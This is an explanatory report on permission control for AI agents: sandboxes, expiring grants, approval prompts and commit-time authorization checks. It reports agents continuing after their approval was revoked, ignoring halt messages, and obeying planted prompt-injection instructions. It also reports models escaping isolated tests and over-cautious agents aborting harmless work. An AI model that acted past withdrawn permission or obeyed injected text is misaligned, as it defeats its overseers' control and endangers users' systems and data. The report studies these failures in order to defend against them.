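Attestation relies on the chip's maker and whoever maintains the approved list being trustworthy. It can also fail if the machine's operator is the adversary. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), which rates 20 ways to govern AI systems while they run, considers operators who subvert attestation or lie about which model they have deployed. Anthropic describes a simpler restriction, under which only approved, company-managed devices can log in to systems that hold model weights.

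Attestation at startup also doesn't check what the agent reads later. If the coding agent follows instructions planted in a bug report, the fingerprints still match because its software hasn't changed.

The table shows how all four measures apply to the bug-fix example, assuming that the company has set them up correctly and that production accepts logins only from its own network.

| What happens | Sandbox | Network rule | Separate accounts and data | Conditions on credentials |
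| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent tries to read the engineer's personal files | Stops it | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| The agent tries to send the repository's passwords to a stranger's website | No effect | Stops it | Limits the loss to test passwords, if staff kept production passwords out | No effect |
| The agent tries a production password it found in the repository | No effect | Stops it | No effect | Stops it |
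| A thief uses the publishing token from another computer | No effect | No effect | Limits the damage to the test server | Stops it |
| The agent wipes the test server with a permitted call | No effect | No effect | Limits the damage to the test server | No effect |
| Staff release the agent's faulty patch to customers | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Network rules on the agent and a check at production both protect against an agent using a production password left within its reach. The check is more dependable because it also covers agents that were started without the proper network rules.

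### An agent limited to one laboratory instrument

In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) gave an agent limited control of a real chemistry instrument that separates the chemicals in a sample and helps identify them by mass. The agent had to find which of six oxidant systems, each at four strengths, produced the most of a particular dye. With four control samples, the experiment used 28 wells on a plate.

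The agent drafted a set of limits for the whole series of measurements. These limits specified the objective, the measure of success, the instrument method, the sample volume, the wells it could use and the maximum number of injections (each a single measurement of one sample). A researcher had to approve the limits once and separately turn on a switch that let the agent act. After that, the agent could choose and submit measurements without asking each time. During the longest period without a message from the researcher, nearly eight and a half hours, it submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results.

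The agent could not send commands to the instrument directly. The software hosting the agent first checked each request against the switch, the emergency stop and the campaign limits. The laboratory's record system then confirmed that the sample existed and belonged to the right project. Finally, a service on the instrument's own computer checked that the method was approved, the queue had room and nobody else was using the instrument.

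These checks blocked or deferred 12 requests during a campaign in which the agent made 465 tool calls. In one case, the agent tried to submit an injection before the researcher turned on the switch. After the refusal, it posted the request for the researcher to review. The other 11 were routine problems, such as duplicate requests and a busy instrument. This is good evidence that the checks worked in normal use, but nobody was trying to get around them.

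An attacker who took over the hosting software could presumably ignore the injection limit and the switch, because that software checked both. The service on the instrument's computer would still refuse unapproved methods.

About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked the agent to measure every well and raised the injection limit from 20 to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the campaign record, bypassing the approval step. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that limits set through the approval process could therefore change later outside it.

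The campaign used 20 injections. The instrument performed another 12 outside it, 11 of them before the researcher approved the campaign, for a total of 32. Those 12 did not count towards the campaign's limit, so a laboratory that cares about an instrument's total use needs to count that separately.

The limit can also affect how an agent works. Liu and colleagues replayed the experiment with a simulated instrument that returned the original measurements. With tighter limits, the agent typically measured the best well at about its seventh injection. With 28 injections, enough for every well, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best one at its 21st. They ran the 28-injection version only once, so this is only weak evidence that a generous limit can make an agent less selective.

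The researcher could turn the switch off at any time, and the change would take effect before the agent's next state-changing action. An emergency stop would block new submissions and prevent new results from waking the agent until somebody released the stop. Neither control would interrupt an injection already under way. That delay is tolerable for a short measurement of a tiny sample, but it could be dangerous if the agent controlled a heater or a robot arm. Liu and colleagues did not use the emergency stop during the physical campaign, so its behaviour there is untested.

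The simulated mode also had a less obvious connection to the real laboratory, because when the team ran it through the deployed system, it replaced only the instrument and the agent's records still went into the real database. The team used a throwaway project to keep those records separate. As at Replit, each database and device that an agent can change needs its own boundary, even if the agent is said to be working in a test environment.

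These checks only control which actions reach the instrument. A person or another system still has to assess whether an experiment is chemically hazardous before approving the campaign.

### How far developers restrict their own agents

In its *Sabotage Risk Report*, first issued in February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its staff were increasingly using coding agents autonomously and that "some but not all" of these agents ran in sandboxes. Charnock and colleagues cite this statement, for which Anthropic gave no percentage.

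The most common autonomous coding agents had various combinations of sandboxing, monitoring, and access to approved websites and some internal tools. Staff occasionally ran small prototypes from their own development environments without further supervision, though usually with restricted tools. The monitors were not yet designed to detect the forms of sabotage the report considers, and Anthropic had not tested them for this.

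Human approval was a limited substitute for a sandbox. Anthropic's coding tool usually asked users before running a shell command that wasn't on their approved list. But the company found that this review was weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task, probably because reviewers almost never saw anything malicious. Most users also automatically approved code changes and simple commands.

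These details may have changed. Anthropic said its safeguards were evolving rapidly, and METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed a second version of the report, dated 3 March. METR expected Anthropic to update the public version to match.

The restrictions around model weights were more thorough. Besides the network and device checks, Anthropic required a second employee to approve access and made users of privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour. It designed this programme to stop most non-state attackers, such as criminal groups, but not sophisticated insiders. But an internal agent may already be running on an approved device in an approved network. If it also inherits an employee's login, it could pass the network and device checks, so a sandbox that withholds the login would be more useful.

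OpenAI has a broader written rule which, according to Charnock and colleagues, requires isolation for any workload that runs model-generated or otherwise untrusted code. That would cover most coding agents, but a company's rule is weaker evidence of isolation than an inspection of its systems, especially since models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all reached the internet from supposedly isolated tests in 2026. Charnock and colleagues want outside evaluators to check which agents run without a sandbox, what those agents can access, and whether the company follows its own criteria.

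## Why is it hard to issue the right permission for each task?

Expiry dates and environment restrictions only help if somebody has first worked out what the agent needs. For the bug fix, an engineer would have to list the necessary files, tools and servers before the agent has read the code to find the bug. The agent gets stuck if the list is too short, and the list protects very little if it includes everything the agent might need.

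Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". Their question appears in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

### One task, several possible plans

Even a fully informed issuer would have trouble identifying the minimum permissions for a task. Zhou and Zhang imagine an assistant that prepares a report from approved records. It could process the records locally, or it could fetch a broader dataset and send it to an outside analysis service, and either plan would produce a good enough report. The local plan discloses much less, but software that trims permissions to fit the outside-service plan would remove nothing if that plan needs all of its permissions.

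The better approach is for the agent to look for a plan that meets the required quality using only permissions it already holds, and to ask for more only if it can't find one. This condition can be written as A(π) ⊆ G, where π is the plan, A(π) is the set of permissions it needs, and G is the set the agent already holds.

The agent may have to explore before it can compare plans, so Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising limited exploration first and requiring a separate request for any further permission. The coding agent could get read access to the repository to find the bug, then ask for permission to publish. But exploration can be harmful too, since the coding agent also used read access to find the administrator's password.

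Another approach is to predict the permissions from the wording of the task. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes that the agent's role set a ceiling, a classifier predict the permissions from the task's context, and company policy forbid certain combinations of permissions. As a first step, Noyan built a dataset of 600 synthetic workplace requests and labelled each with the minimum permissions it required, out of 15. Noyan acknowledges that this does not prove the design works. A classifier would also have the same problem as the engineer, because a request to fix the login bug doesn't name the file that contains the bug.

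### A task that starts narrow

PORTICO, the system that withdraws a permission when its subtask ends, starts the agent with few permissions and lets it request more as it works. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes it as a monitor between the language model and its tools. Each task has a written contract that lists what the agent can use at the start, what it can request later, what ends each extra permission, and what is forbidden throughout.

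In the main example, an agent has to add an optional timeout setting to the file that defines a program's interface and carry it through to the file that handles serialization (converting data into a form the program can store or send). At the start, the agent can read and edit the interface file and its test file, and run the interface tests.

The agent first tries to read notes on packaging. The contract forbids this, so the monitor refuses. The agent then asks for the serialization file, which the contract lists as available on request. The request itself doesn't open the file, but the monitor issues a grant, and on its next turn the agent receives one handle for reading the file and another for writing to it. Each handle is an opaque reference that works only for that file and that kind of action, and only while the grant is live.

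The agent reads the file, edits it and runs the tests. Once the tests pass, the monitor withdraws the grant before evaluating the agent's next call. The file's name may still be in the agent's context, but if the agent uses the old handle again, the monitor rejects the call.

The monitor launched the tests itself, so it can rely on the result. If the agent only writes that it has finished the subtask, the monitor records the claim but doesn't change the grant. The agent also can't get a second grant for the same file by arguing for one, because that requires a new event from a trusted source, such as a person's approval or the start of a new phase.

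### What PORTICO gained and what it cost

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with an otherwise identical system that issued the same grants at the same moments but never withdrew them.

| | PORTICO | Same grants, never withdrawn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks completed | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Later reuses of a closed grant that the system allowed | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Forbidden writes through an old handle, in a fixed script | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
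| Forbidden actions by a live model after a planted instruction | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The middle rows are nearly true by definition, because a system that never withdraws a handle will keep accepting it. Santos-Grueiro describes the scripted writes as a check that the protocol works as specified. The first row is more informative because it shows that withdrawal did no harm on those tasks. The last row is also more informative. In it, Qwen3-Coder 30B, a coding model, had a leftover handle and every time followed a planted instruction to misuse it, though six staged cases can't show how often this would happen in real work.

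A separate set of 37 coding tasks, each run five times, illustrates the issuer's dilemma. With only the narrow starting permissions, the agent completed 21% of runs. When it could also request grants, it completed 87%. With a fixed, broader list of permissions, it completed 97%, but stayed within the task's limits in only 92% of those runs, compared with all runs under PORTICO.

PORTICO's results were weaker on real code. On 14 tasks based on public Python projects, the agent completed them all without a forbidden action under every arrangement, including unrestricted access, so PORTICO had no misbehaviour to prevent. In supplementary runs covering 42 combinations of task and model setup, agents completed 31 under PORTICO and all 42 when grants lasted for the whole task. Some contracts ended a grant too early or gave the agent no way to get a new one, and some agents didn't ask again.

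The tasks were small, and Santos-Grueiro wrote their contracts. For the main violation rates, the same contract determined both what the monitor blocked and what the scorer counted as a violation. A rate of zero therefore means that PORTICO enforced the contract, but the contract could still contain mistakes, which the monitor would enforce too. Nobody measured how long contracts take to write or whether two people would write the same one.

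PORTICO also requires a contract's author to anticipate what an agent might need, which is easier than knowing what it will need, but not always possible. In this example, the author had to specify in advance that the agent might need the serialization file. If the agent had needed a third file that the contract didn't mention, it would have been stuck.

The guarantee holds only if every tool call passes through the monitor. It doesn't cover a shell command that opens a network connection by some other path. When the monitor can't classify a command, it either refuses the command or requires explicit approval, which means involving a person again.

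### Approval fatigue

Suppose an agent makes 30 calls a minute and one in twenty needs approval. The engineer would face 90 decisions an hour, nearly all of them about harmless actions.

When agents ask for permission too often, people learn to click "allow" just to keep the work moving. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, compares this to attacks in which a criminal with a stolen password floods the owner's phone with login requests until the owner approves one. Silverlock compares it to User Account Control, the Windows feature that asked people to confirm so many actions that they stopped paying attention to the prompts. Anthropic's finding that its reviewers were easy to mislead fits this pattern.

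An obvious remedy for repeated approval prompts is a button that saves the approval. It turns a decision about one action into a standing permission, usually while the person approving it is in the middle of something else. How much that permission allows depends on what the software saves. If an engineer approves publishing one patch to the test server, the software might save approval for that exact command, any publishing to that server, or any use of the publishing tool. Approving only the exact command is safe but nearly useless, because the next patch will be different and the prompt will return. Approving any use of the tool ends the prompts but also lets the agent publish to every other server the tool can reach.

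A credential can also allow more than the user approved. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user approves sending one summary to Alice, but the system issues a general permission to send mail, which would also let the agent send the summary to Bob. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth, as a way to put finer detail into a token, but the receiving service still has to check that detail.

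Approvals can also be reusable without being broad. Zhou and Zhang recommend grouping related calls into one request and reusing the answer only while its conditions hold. With one approval, for example, the engineer could allow up to three patches from one branch to the test server until the bug is closed.

Some companies may just be asking for human approval less often. In ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation*, a manager at JumpCloud, which sells identity-management software, cites the company's survey of 800 IT leaders in Britain and the United States. A quarter of organisations required human review before high-risk AI actions, down from 40% six months earlier. JumpCloud's products address this problem, so the figures need independent confirmation.

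### Cloudflare's templates

Silverlock's Agent Access Model, the Cloudflare design, reduces prompts by moving most human decisions into task templates. Someone writes one template for each kind of task, and it is reused every time that task runs. The agent can act within the template's limits without a prompt, except for a few high-risk actions that policy reserves for a person.

In the worked example, an agent reconciles a company's accounts every night. Its permissions last ten minutes and allow it to fetch a report from a payment processor, read two ledgers, contact the processor's support desk and post a summary to the finance team. The report contains protected data, so the system removes the agent's access to the processor and the support desk before the agent sees it. One ledger contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to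 comply but fails because it no longer has the access to the support desk that it started with.

Silverlock calls this mechanism the Trust Ratchet because permissions can only shrink during a task. PORTICO starts with little access and grants more on request. The ratchet suits tasks whose steps are known in advance, such as nightly accounts. A bug fix is less predictable, and an agent that reads a protected file early might lose access it needs later. Silverlock concedes that broad ratchet rules will also block harmless work.

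The templates should improve with use. The system proposes removing a permission if many successful runs never use it, and can propose adding one if the same request is repeatedly refused in failed runs. A person must approve each change, because an attacker could repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine, and an unused permission may exist for a rare emergency. Changes apply only to future tasks. The design looks sensible, but it comes from a company that sells network security, and Silverlock gives no measurements of how it performs.

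### When a token runs out too soon

A permission with the right scope can still end at the wrong moment. Suppose publishing the bug fix means changing the structure of the test database and then installing the new code. If the token expires between the two steps, the server is left running the old code on the changed database, and may work worse than before. The host can avoid this by checking the remaining time before it starts any operation that the agent shouldn't leave half done. It could also request a token that lasts for the whole operation, or keep a way to undo it.

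Mismatched clocks cause smaller failures that are annoying to diagnose. If the issuer's clock runs 30 seconds ahead of the test server's, the server may reject a new token because its start time appears to be in the future. Servers usually tolerate a small difference to avoid this. Allowing one extra minute after expiry stretches a 5-minute token to 6 minutes, which hardly matters, but it makes a 10-second token last 70 seconds.

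An outage at the issuer can also cut an agent off in the middle of a task. Silverlock requires the shared control system to fail closed, meaning agents lose access when it breaks. This protects the data but disrupts the business. After one bad outage, an operations team will be tempted to keep a permanent key for emergencies, which a thief could use at any time.

### Permanent keys and forgotten pilots

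Some older services accept only a permanent key, which an intermediary like the credential wallet can hold for the agent. Zhou and Zhang describe one such system, SUDP, in which a custodian checks that the user approved a specific operation and then carries it out itself. The agent's access to the custodian can expire even though the key can't. But a thief who breaks into the custodian gets the permanent key, so this protects only against a compromised agent.

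NIST also observes that giving an agent a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get a trial running. According to the ITPro article, a team typically connects an agent through an existing account to show that it is useful, and when the trial succeeds, the agent goes into production with its original token still active. The agent then receives wider permissions for new tasks, and it keeps the access it inherited even if the person who set it up changes jobs.

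JumpCloud, a vendor, found in its own survey that only 21% of organisations had controls for accounts belonging to software. The article recommends giving every production agent a named owner and regularly reviewing its access. A company could go further and make trial credentials expire on the day the trial is due to end, so that access continues only if somebody decides to extend it.

### Two agents and one purchase

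Permissions that each stay within a user's limit can together exceed it. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user authorises an agent to buy one item. The agent delegates to two purchasing agents and allows each of them to buy one. Both obey their limits, but the user ends up with two items.

Agents that share a single record of the remaining quantity can still buy more than remains. If Agent B checks the record after Agent A does but before A buys, both could see one item left and try to buy it. The fix is to check and reserve the item in one indivisible step. When Agent A asks, the system confirms that one item remains and sets it aside for A, so Agent B finds nothing left.

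Retries can also break the limit. If A's purchase times out, the shop may or may not have completed it. A shop that supports fixed purchase identifiers can recognise a repeated request and ignore it. But an agent may respond to a timeout by making a new plan, such as switching to another shop, and the identifier no longer matches. The system should therefore keep the item reserved until it learns what happened to the original order, even if someone has since withdrawn the permission.

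Surapani and colleagues name two main unresolved gaps in agent authorisation. One is aggregation bounds, which limit the combined effect of permitted actions, and the other is enforcement at the moment an agent acts.

An agent that serves several people raises a different problem. Silverlock describes an agent in a team's chat channel where Alice may see revenue data and Bob may not. If the agent summarises a discussion using Alice's access and then answers a question from Bob, it can leak the data to him. The company could give the agent only the permissions that both people hold, or run each person's tasks separately, but either choice makes a shared agent less useful. Silverlock knows of no widely deployed system that solves this problem end to end.

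### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST is trying to turn existing identity standards into common practice for agents. Its February 2026 concept paper proposed a demonstration project and listed candidate standards, including OAuth for granting access, SPIFFE for giving running software an identity, and SCIM for creating and removing accounts across systems. One possible use case is an agent that develops and deploys software, similar to the bug-fixing agent.

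After receiving more than 600 responses, NIST published ten principles in October in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they call for access that is minimal, temporary and revocable, with people involved when the stakes are higher. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. The principles also distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what it decides to try. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten.

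NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, plans to produce a practice guide with working examples built from commercial products. NIST was still collecting comments in November, according to the project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The initial project covers agents that a company runs on systems it can observe and control. It excludes agents from untrusted outside sources, for which the permission issuer knows least about what a task will need.

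## Does an agent stop when its permission is withdrawn mid-task?

An agent can't react to a withdrawal it doesn't know about. Suppose an engineer approves publishing the bug fix, and the agent reads the approval and then spends ten minutes running tests. If the engineer withdraws the approval during those ten minutes, the agent will probably publish anyway, unless it learns of the change or the test server refuses the code.

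*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a deployment whose only approval is revoked while the files stay unchanged. A system that compares the files with the approved version finds no difference and deploys them. The comparison works as designed, but it can't detect that the approval was revoked. Santos-Grueiro's earlier work, PORTICO, withdraws a permission once the agent has finished with it, whereas this paper deals with a permission that is lost before the agent has used it.

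### The gap between checking and acting

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. A program checks a condition, the condition changes, and the program then acts on the old result. The gap between the check and the action may last a fraction of a second in ordinary software, but it can be much longer for an agent because the language model has to generate text between steps, and sometimes the agent also waits for a person or another agent. Zhou and Zhang point out that a message waiting in a queue may become invalid because the recipient's details change or someone withdraws approval to send it.

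Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built 66 tasks to test agents for this flaw, for example when a file changes after the agent has checked it. Combining rewritten prompts, monitoring for changes and fused tools reduced the share of agent runs with the flaw from 12% to 8%. The flaw is harder to catch in Santos-Grueiro's deployment because the data there stays the same, unlike in these tasks.

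### Five conditions at the moment of change

Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorization. The commit is the moment a change takes effect, such as when the test server accepts the new code. At that moment, the service making the change must find one complete and current justification for that exact change, or refuse it. A justification may have to meet up to five conditions.

| Condition | Meaning | In the bug fix |
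| --- | --- | --- |
| Live grant | The approval still stands | The engineer hasn't withdrawn it and it hasn't expired |
| Current premises | The facts behind the approval still hold | The test server still runs the version the engineer looked at |
| Ready dependencies | Work that must come first is finished | The tests have passed |
| Exact binding | The approval covers this change and no other | It names this patch and this server |
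| Eligible path | The run or branch that is acting may still act | Nobody has cancelled this attempt |

The company's policy for each kind of action lists the conditions that apply. Every policy must require a live grant and an exact binding, but the other conditions vary by action. For example, some actions don't depend on earlier work.

All the facts must also come from the same approval. Suppose a support ticket is at version 7 when a manager gives approval 3 for a change to it. Someone edits the ticket, making it version 8, and the manager gives approval 4 for the same change. The manager then withdraws approval 4 but forgets about approval 3.

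Software that checks each fact separately could find that approval 3 is still in force and that approval 4 matches version 8, the current version of the ticket. Both checks would pass and the software would make the change, even though approval 3 was for a different version and approval 4 is no longer in force.

Commit-time authorization checks each approval as a whole. Approval 3 fails because the ticket has changed, and approval 4 fails because the manager withdrew it. If approval 4 were still valid, the change could go ahead on that approval alone, even though approval 3 is outdated.

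Santos-Grueiro checked this reasoning in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The proof shows that, in the model, any approval the system accepts is live and was given at the current version. It assumes that the approval services are honest and never reuse an identifier. In the experiments, mixed approvals appear only in purpose-built cases, so it isn't known whether this mistake happens in deployed products.

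### Seventeen approvals that didn't cover the action

There is better evidence that products get approvals wrong in simpler ways. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for since-fixed flaws in OpenClaw, Claude Code (Anthropic's coding tool) and Cursor (a code editor with a built-in agent). In each case, the product did something its user's or operator's approval didn't cover.

In five of them, something changed after the approval. GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026) describes one of these, in OpenClaw, where a caller could get approval to run a script, rewrite it, and then run the new version under the old approval. Cursor had a similar flaw in how it handled the entries that tell it how to start outside tool servers. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), once a user had accepted a harmless entry in a shared repository, an attacker who could edit the repository could replace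 that entry with a malicious command, and Cursor didn't ask for approval again.

In the other 12 cases, nothing changed between the approval and the action. OpenClaw let a user approve a command for one machine and then ran it on another. In another case, its approval prompt left out some of the command's arguments. Claude Code let a user approve a plugin at one exact version but could install the latest code from a branch with the same name.

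Expiry dates and revocation would have done little about those 12, because the approval was still valid but didn't describe what the product did. The UT Austin lecture *Authorization you build* teaches the rule that approval binds "one exact effect to one exact state, never a goal".

The advisories contain less evidence about withdrawn permissions. In the closest case, an OpenClaw action waiting in a queue still ran after an operator had tightened the policy. Santos-Grueiro also cites a fault in Jenkins, a tool for building and releasing software, that let users rebuild a project with a script whose approval had been revoked. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, and Santos-Grueiro chose the selection rules, so the 12-to-5 split can't show how common each fault is.

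Software that pauses for approval can have the same gap. *Human-in-the-loop*, from the widely used agent-building toolkit LangChain, describes an approval step that saves the agent's state, waits for a person's decision and then resumes. Santos-Grueiro found that version 1.4.4 didn't recheck the policy or the outside facts before running the tool. In 23 test runs, the owner of a record changed something at this point, and LangChain carried out all 28 waiting writes without valid authority. In matching runs, an added check blocked all 28. The model had no turn between the change and the write, so a better-behaved model would have made no difference.

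An agent can also invalidate its own approval. All five models in the study grouped two writes into one message, and both writes were approved at version 7 of a ticket. The first write moved the ticket to version 8, which invalidated the approval for the second, but LangChain still carried out the second write.

Approval pauses have another weakness. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found that, in five agent frameworks, pausing one action didn't hold back others running in parallel.

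### What agents did when an approval changed

Santos-Grueiro's largest test of agents' own behaviour used 18 tasks that involved lasting changes to records on local services. The agent could read records, prepare a change and write it. Its instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions under which it was given still held.

When the agent's first preparation or write returned, the record's owner changed one of these facts, for instance by withdrawing the approval or cancelling the run. In some runs, the agent got no signal. In others, the result of its preparation included a factual notice of the change. In a third group, the agent got no notice but had a tool for checking the approval's status.

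Each of the 18 tasks had two possible changes, which gave 36 runs per model for each kind of signal. The table shows the number of runs in which the agent completed its task with a change it no longer had permission to make. In these runs, the service did nothing to stop the agent.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
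| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

The "no signal" column overstates the models' failures, because in 22 of the 36 runs the agent had no tool that could reveal that the owner had withdrawn the approval or the run's right to act. Only the other 14 runs tested whether the agent would check its permission again before acting. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 8 of those 14 without authority, Sonnet 5.5 completed 9 and Gemma completed 13.

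A notice made a large difference, particularly for the three strongest models. Qwen often didn't benefit because in 12 of its 15 unauthorized completions it sent its write together with the preparation request, before the notice could arrive.

The status tool helped only if the agent used it. After the change, GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status in 34 of 36 runs, but Sonnet 5.5 did so in only 12. Both had the same instructions, so knowing the rule didn't reliably lead an agent to check whether it still had permission.

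Fable 5's row needs more caution because Anthropic's interface refused 107 of the model's 288 runs across the whole study. It refused them under a category for cyber-related requests, which also covers harmless security work. It refused every run of three tasks and none of six others, so the figures describe a selected set of tasks. Of the 36 planned runs with a notice, 13 have no answer.

The study is also small, with synthetic tasks that each model ran once per condition. But even when the comparison was limited to runs that were identical up to the notice, every model had fewer unauthorized completions with the notice than without it, so the benefit is unlikely to be chance.

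A separate test shows how caution can look like obedience. The environment explicitly flagged a record as invalid, and the model had to choose between committing and aborting. Sonnet 5.5 committed none of the 215 flagged records, and GPT-5.6 Sol committed only four. But GPT-5.6 Sol also aborted all 54 harmless cases, and Sonnet 5.5 aborted 32 of them. An agent that stops whenever it is unsure will rarely exceed its permissions, but it will also complete little work.

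Ordinary measures of success can miss that an agent kept acting after its permission was withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro took three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a standard test for agents, and revoked the agent's permission just before its first change to the database. Gemma, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5.5 made the change anyway in all 12 unprotected runs. The official scorer gave every run full marks because it checks only whether the final database matches the expected one.

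### Asking an agent to stop

The results with a notice probably depend heavily on the rule in the instructions. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested agents that had no such rule. Each agent had to run a read-only health check on a server. After its first or second command, it received a message saying that the operation had been halted and telling it to issue no further commands.

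Across 40 runs, agents using GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never stopped when their permission was withdrawn. They never mentioned the withdrawal message when it appeared in a command's output. In all 20 runs where it came as a message in the conversation, they acknowledged it but finished the task anyway. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs.

Those models are old, but a later test by Munirathinam included Claude Sonnet 5. Six models were each asked to stop in 20 runs. They stopped in 28 of the 120 runs, including all 20 of Gemini's. None of the other five, including Sonnet 5, stopped in more than 5 runs. Munirathinam then had the software running the agent end the loop as soon as the halt message appeared, which necessarily stopped all 120 runs.

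The two studies used different models, tasks and messages, so they can't show how much the stated rule contributed, but there is good reason to expect it to matter. A line in a server's output that orders the agent to stop looks just like prompt injection, and Munirathinam acknowledges that a malicious server could send one. An agent that has learned to distrust such text has some reason to carry on. It can more easily act on a notice that an approval has been withdrawn if the operator has already told it what to do when that happens.

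An operator should therefore write the rule into the agent's instructions and send it a notice when a permission changes. Both steps take little effort and let the agent stop in an orderly way. Neither is enough to stop a compromised agent, because an attacker can tell it to ignore the notice.

### What agents did after a refusal

Santos-Grueiro also tested protected publishing with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. The agent had to fix one of two old bugs in Requests, a Python library, then test the fix and publish it to production. A service outside the agent's sandbox held the official repository and the approvals, including a separate one for publishing to staging.

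GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5.5 each ran both tasks twice under each condition, making 12 runs per condition. When the service checked only that the repository was in the expected state, all 12 runs published to production after the approval had been revoked. When it also checked the approval, it refused every attempt to publish after revocation and accepted all 12 publications from runs where nothing had been revoked.

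After a silent revocation, none of these agents checked the approval's status before trying to publish. When the attempt was refused, they published to staging in 11 of the 12 runs and stopped in the other. The instructions had told them to use staging if they lost the production approval, so publishing there was the right response. These runs don't show what an agent would do if the only other route were one its operators had forgotten to close.

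Qwen and Gemma mostly failed to finish the work even without a revocation. They published in only 2 of their 32 runs, so their results provide little evidence of how they respond to a refusal.

In the study with 18 tasks, each model had 42 protected runs in which the agent could get back within the rules, for example by finishing work that had to come first. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 30 of them, Gemma in 27, and Sonnet 5.5 in 16. Refusing a write prevents the harm, but a person often has to finish the task.

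### Why a last-minute check can still be too early

Even if the host checks the approval again just before it sends the change, an engineer could withdraw the approval after that check and before the server acts. Some gap always remains if the check and the change are separate operations.

The solution is to make the check and the change a single operation. The server locks the relevant records, checks the approval, makes the change and then releases the lock. A withdrawal that arrives during this process has to wait, so every withdrawal takes effect either before the check or after the change. Santos-Grueiro's software, CommitGate, also checks the approval beforehand to catch problems early, but the server's check determines whether the change goes ahead.

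Santos-Grueiro compared these arrangements on three systems, each with four authorized and four unauthorized changes. Rechecking the record before acting still let through 9 of the 12 unauthorized changes. The locked check let through none of them and accepted all 12 authorized changes.

*Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) tested a similar mechanism. In thousands of recorded agent actions, software changed the permissions or the target after the first check. A system that made only the first check carried out all 4,403 actions that had become invalid. Adding Shu's final check stopped all of them and allowed all 5,899 valid ones. The changes were artificial, so the results show that the mechanism works but not how often permissions change in real use.

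### When two services are involved

A lock works if the same service holds both the approval and the record, but often they are in separate services. For example, a ticket service can lock its own tickets, but it can't stop a manager from withdrawing an approval in a different system.

Santos-Grueiro handles this with a reservation, which works like a voucher for one change:

1. The agent's software presents the approval and the exact change to the approval service.
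2. The approval service checks that the approval is still valid. It then issues a reservation that names the approval, the change, the ticket's version, an expiry time and a number that can be used only once.
3. The ticket service checks the reservation, makes the change and marks the number as used, all in one operation.

If the manager withdraws the approval before step 2, the approval service issues no reservation. If the manager withdraws it between steps 2 and 3, the ticket service isn't notified and will accept the reservation until it expires. In one test, the approval service issued a reservation at tick 10 of a simulated clock, set to expire at tick 12. The approval was revoked at tick 11, but the ticket service would still accept the reservation at tick 12. It refused the reservation at tick 13.

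The delay is limited because the ticket service can accept the reservation for at most τ + 2ε after issue, where τ is the reservation's lifetime and each service's clock is within ε of the correct time. The approval service's clock may be ahead by ε, which sets the expiry time ε too late. The ticket service's clock may be behind by ε, which delays its rejection of the reservation by another ε. With a one-second lifetime and clocks accurate to 5 milliseconds, the limit is 1.01 seconds.

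A reservation allows only one action, which the approval service has already checked, while a stolen 5-minute token could allow 150. The reservation can also be very short-lived, because the software requests it only after the model has decided what to do.

A company that can't tolerate even a second's delay needs revocable reservations or services that coordinate every change. Either would require the services to communicate again before the change, which would have to wait if they couldn't.

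### Cost and lost work

CommitGate's extra checking added an average of 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the median time for the first check, compared with simpler software that applied the same rules. The complete process, including the reservation and the change itself, took a median of about 47 to 57 milliseconds. This would take up less than 3% of the time of an agent making 30 calls a minute. The tests used machines in a single data-centre zone, and services farther apart would take longer.

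A reservation that expires too soon hurts performance more than the checking does. With 16 workers changing separate records, about 96% of attempts finished when reservations lasted 100 milliseconds, and nearly all finished when they lasted 300. But when all the workers ran in a single process on a desktop computer, the typical delay before using a reservation was 342 milliseconds, and almost no attempts finished with the 100-millisecond lifetime. The lifetime has to allow for delays in the agent's own software.

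When all 16 workers tried to change the same record, only one succeeded each time. Its change moved the record to a new version, which made the other 15 reservations out of date. Giving reservations a longer lifetime can't fix that, so the other workers have to read the record again and get new approval.

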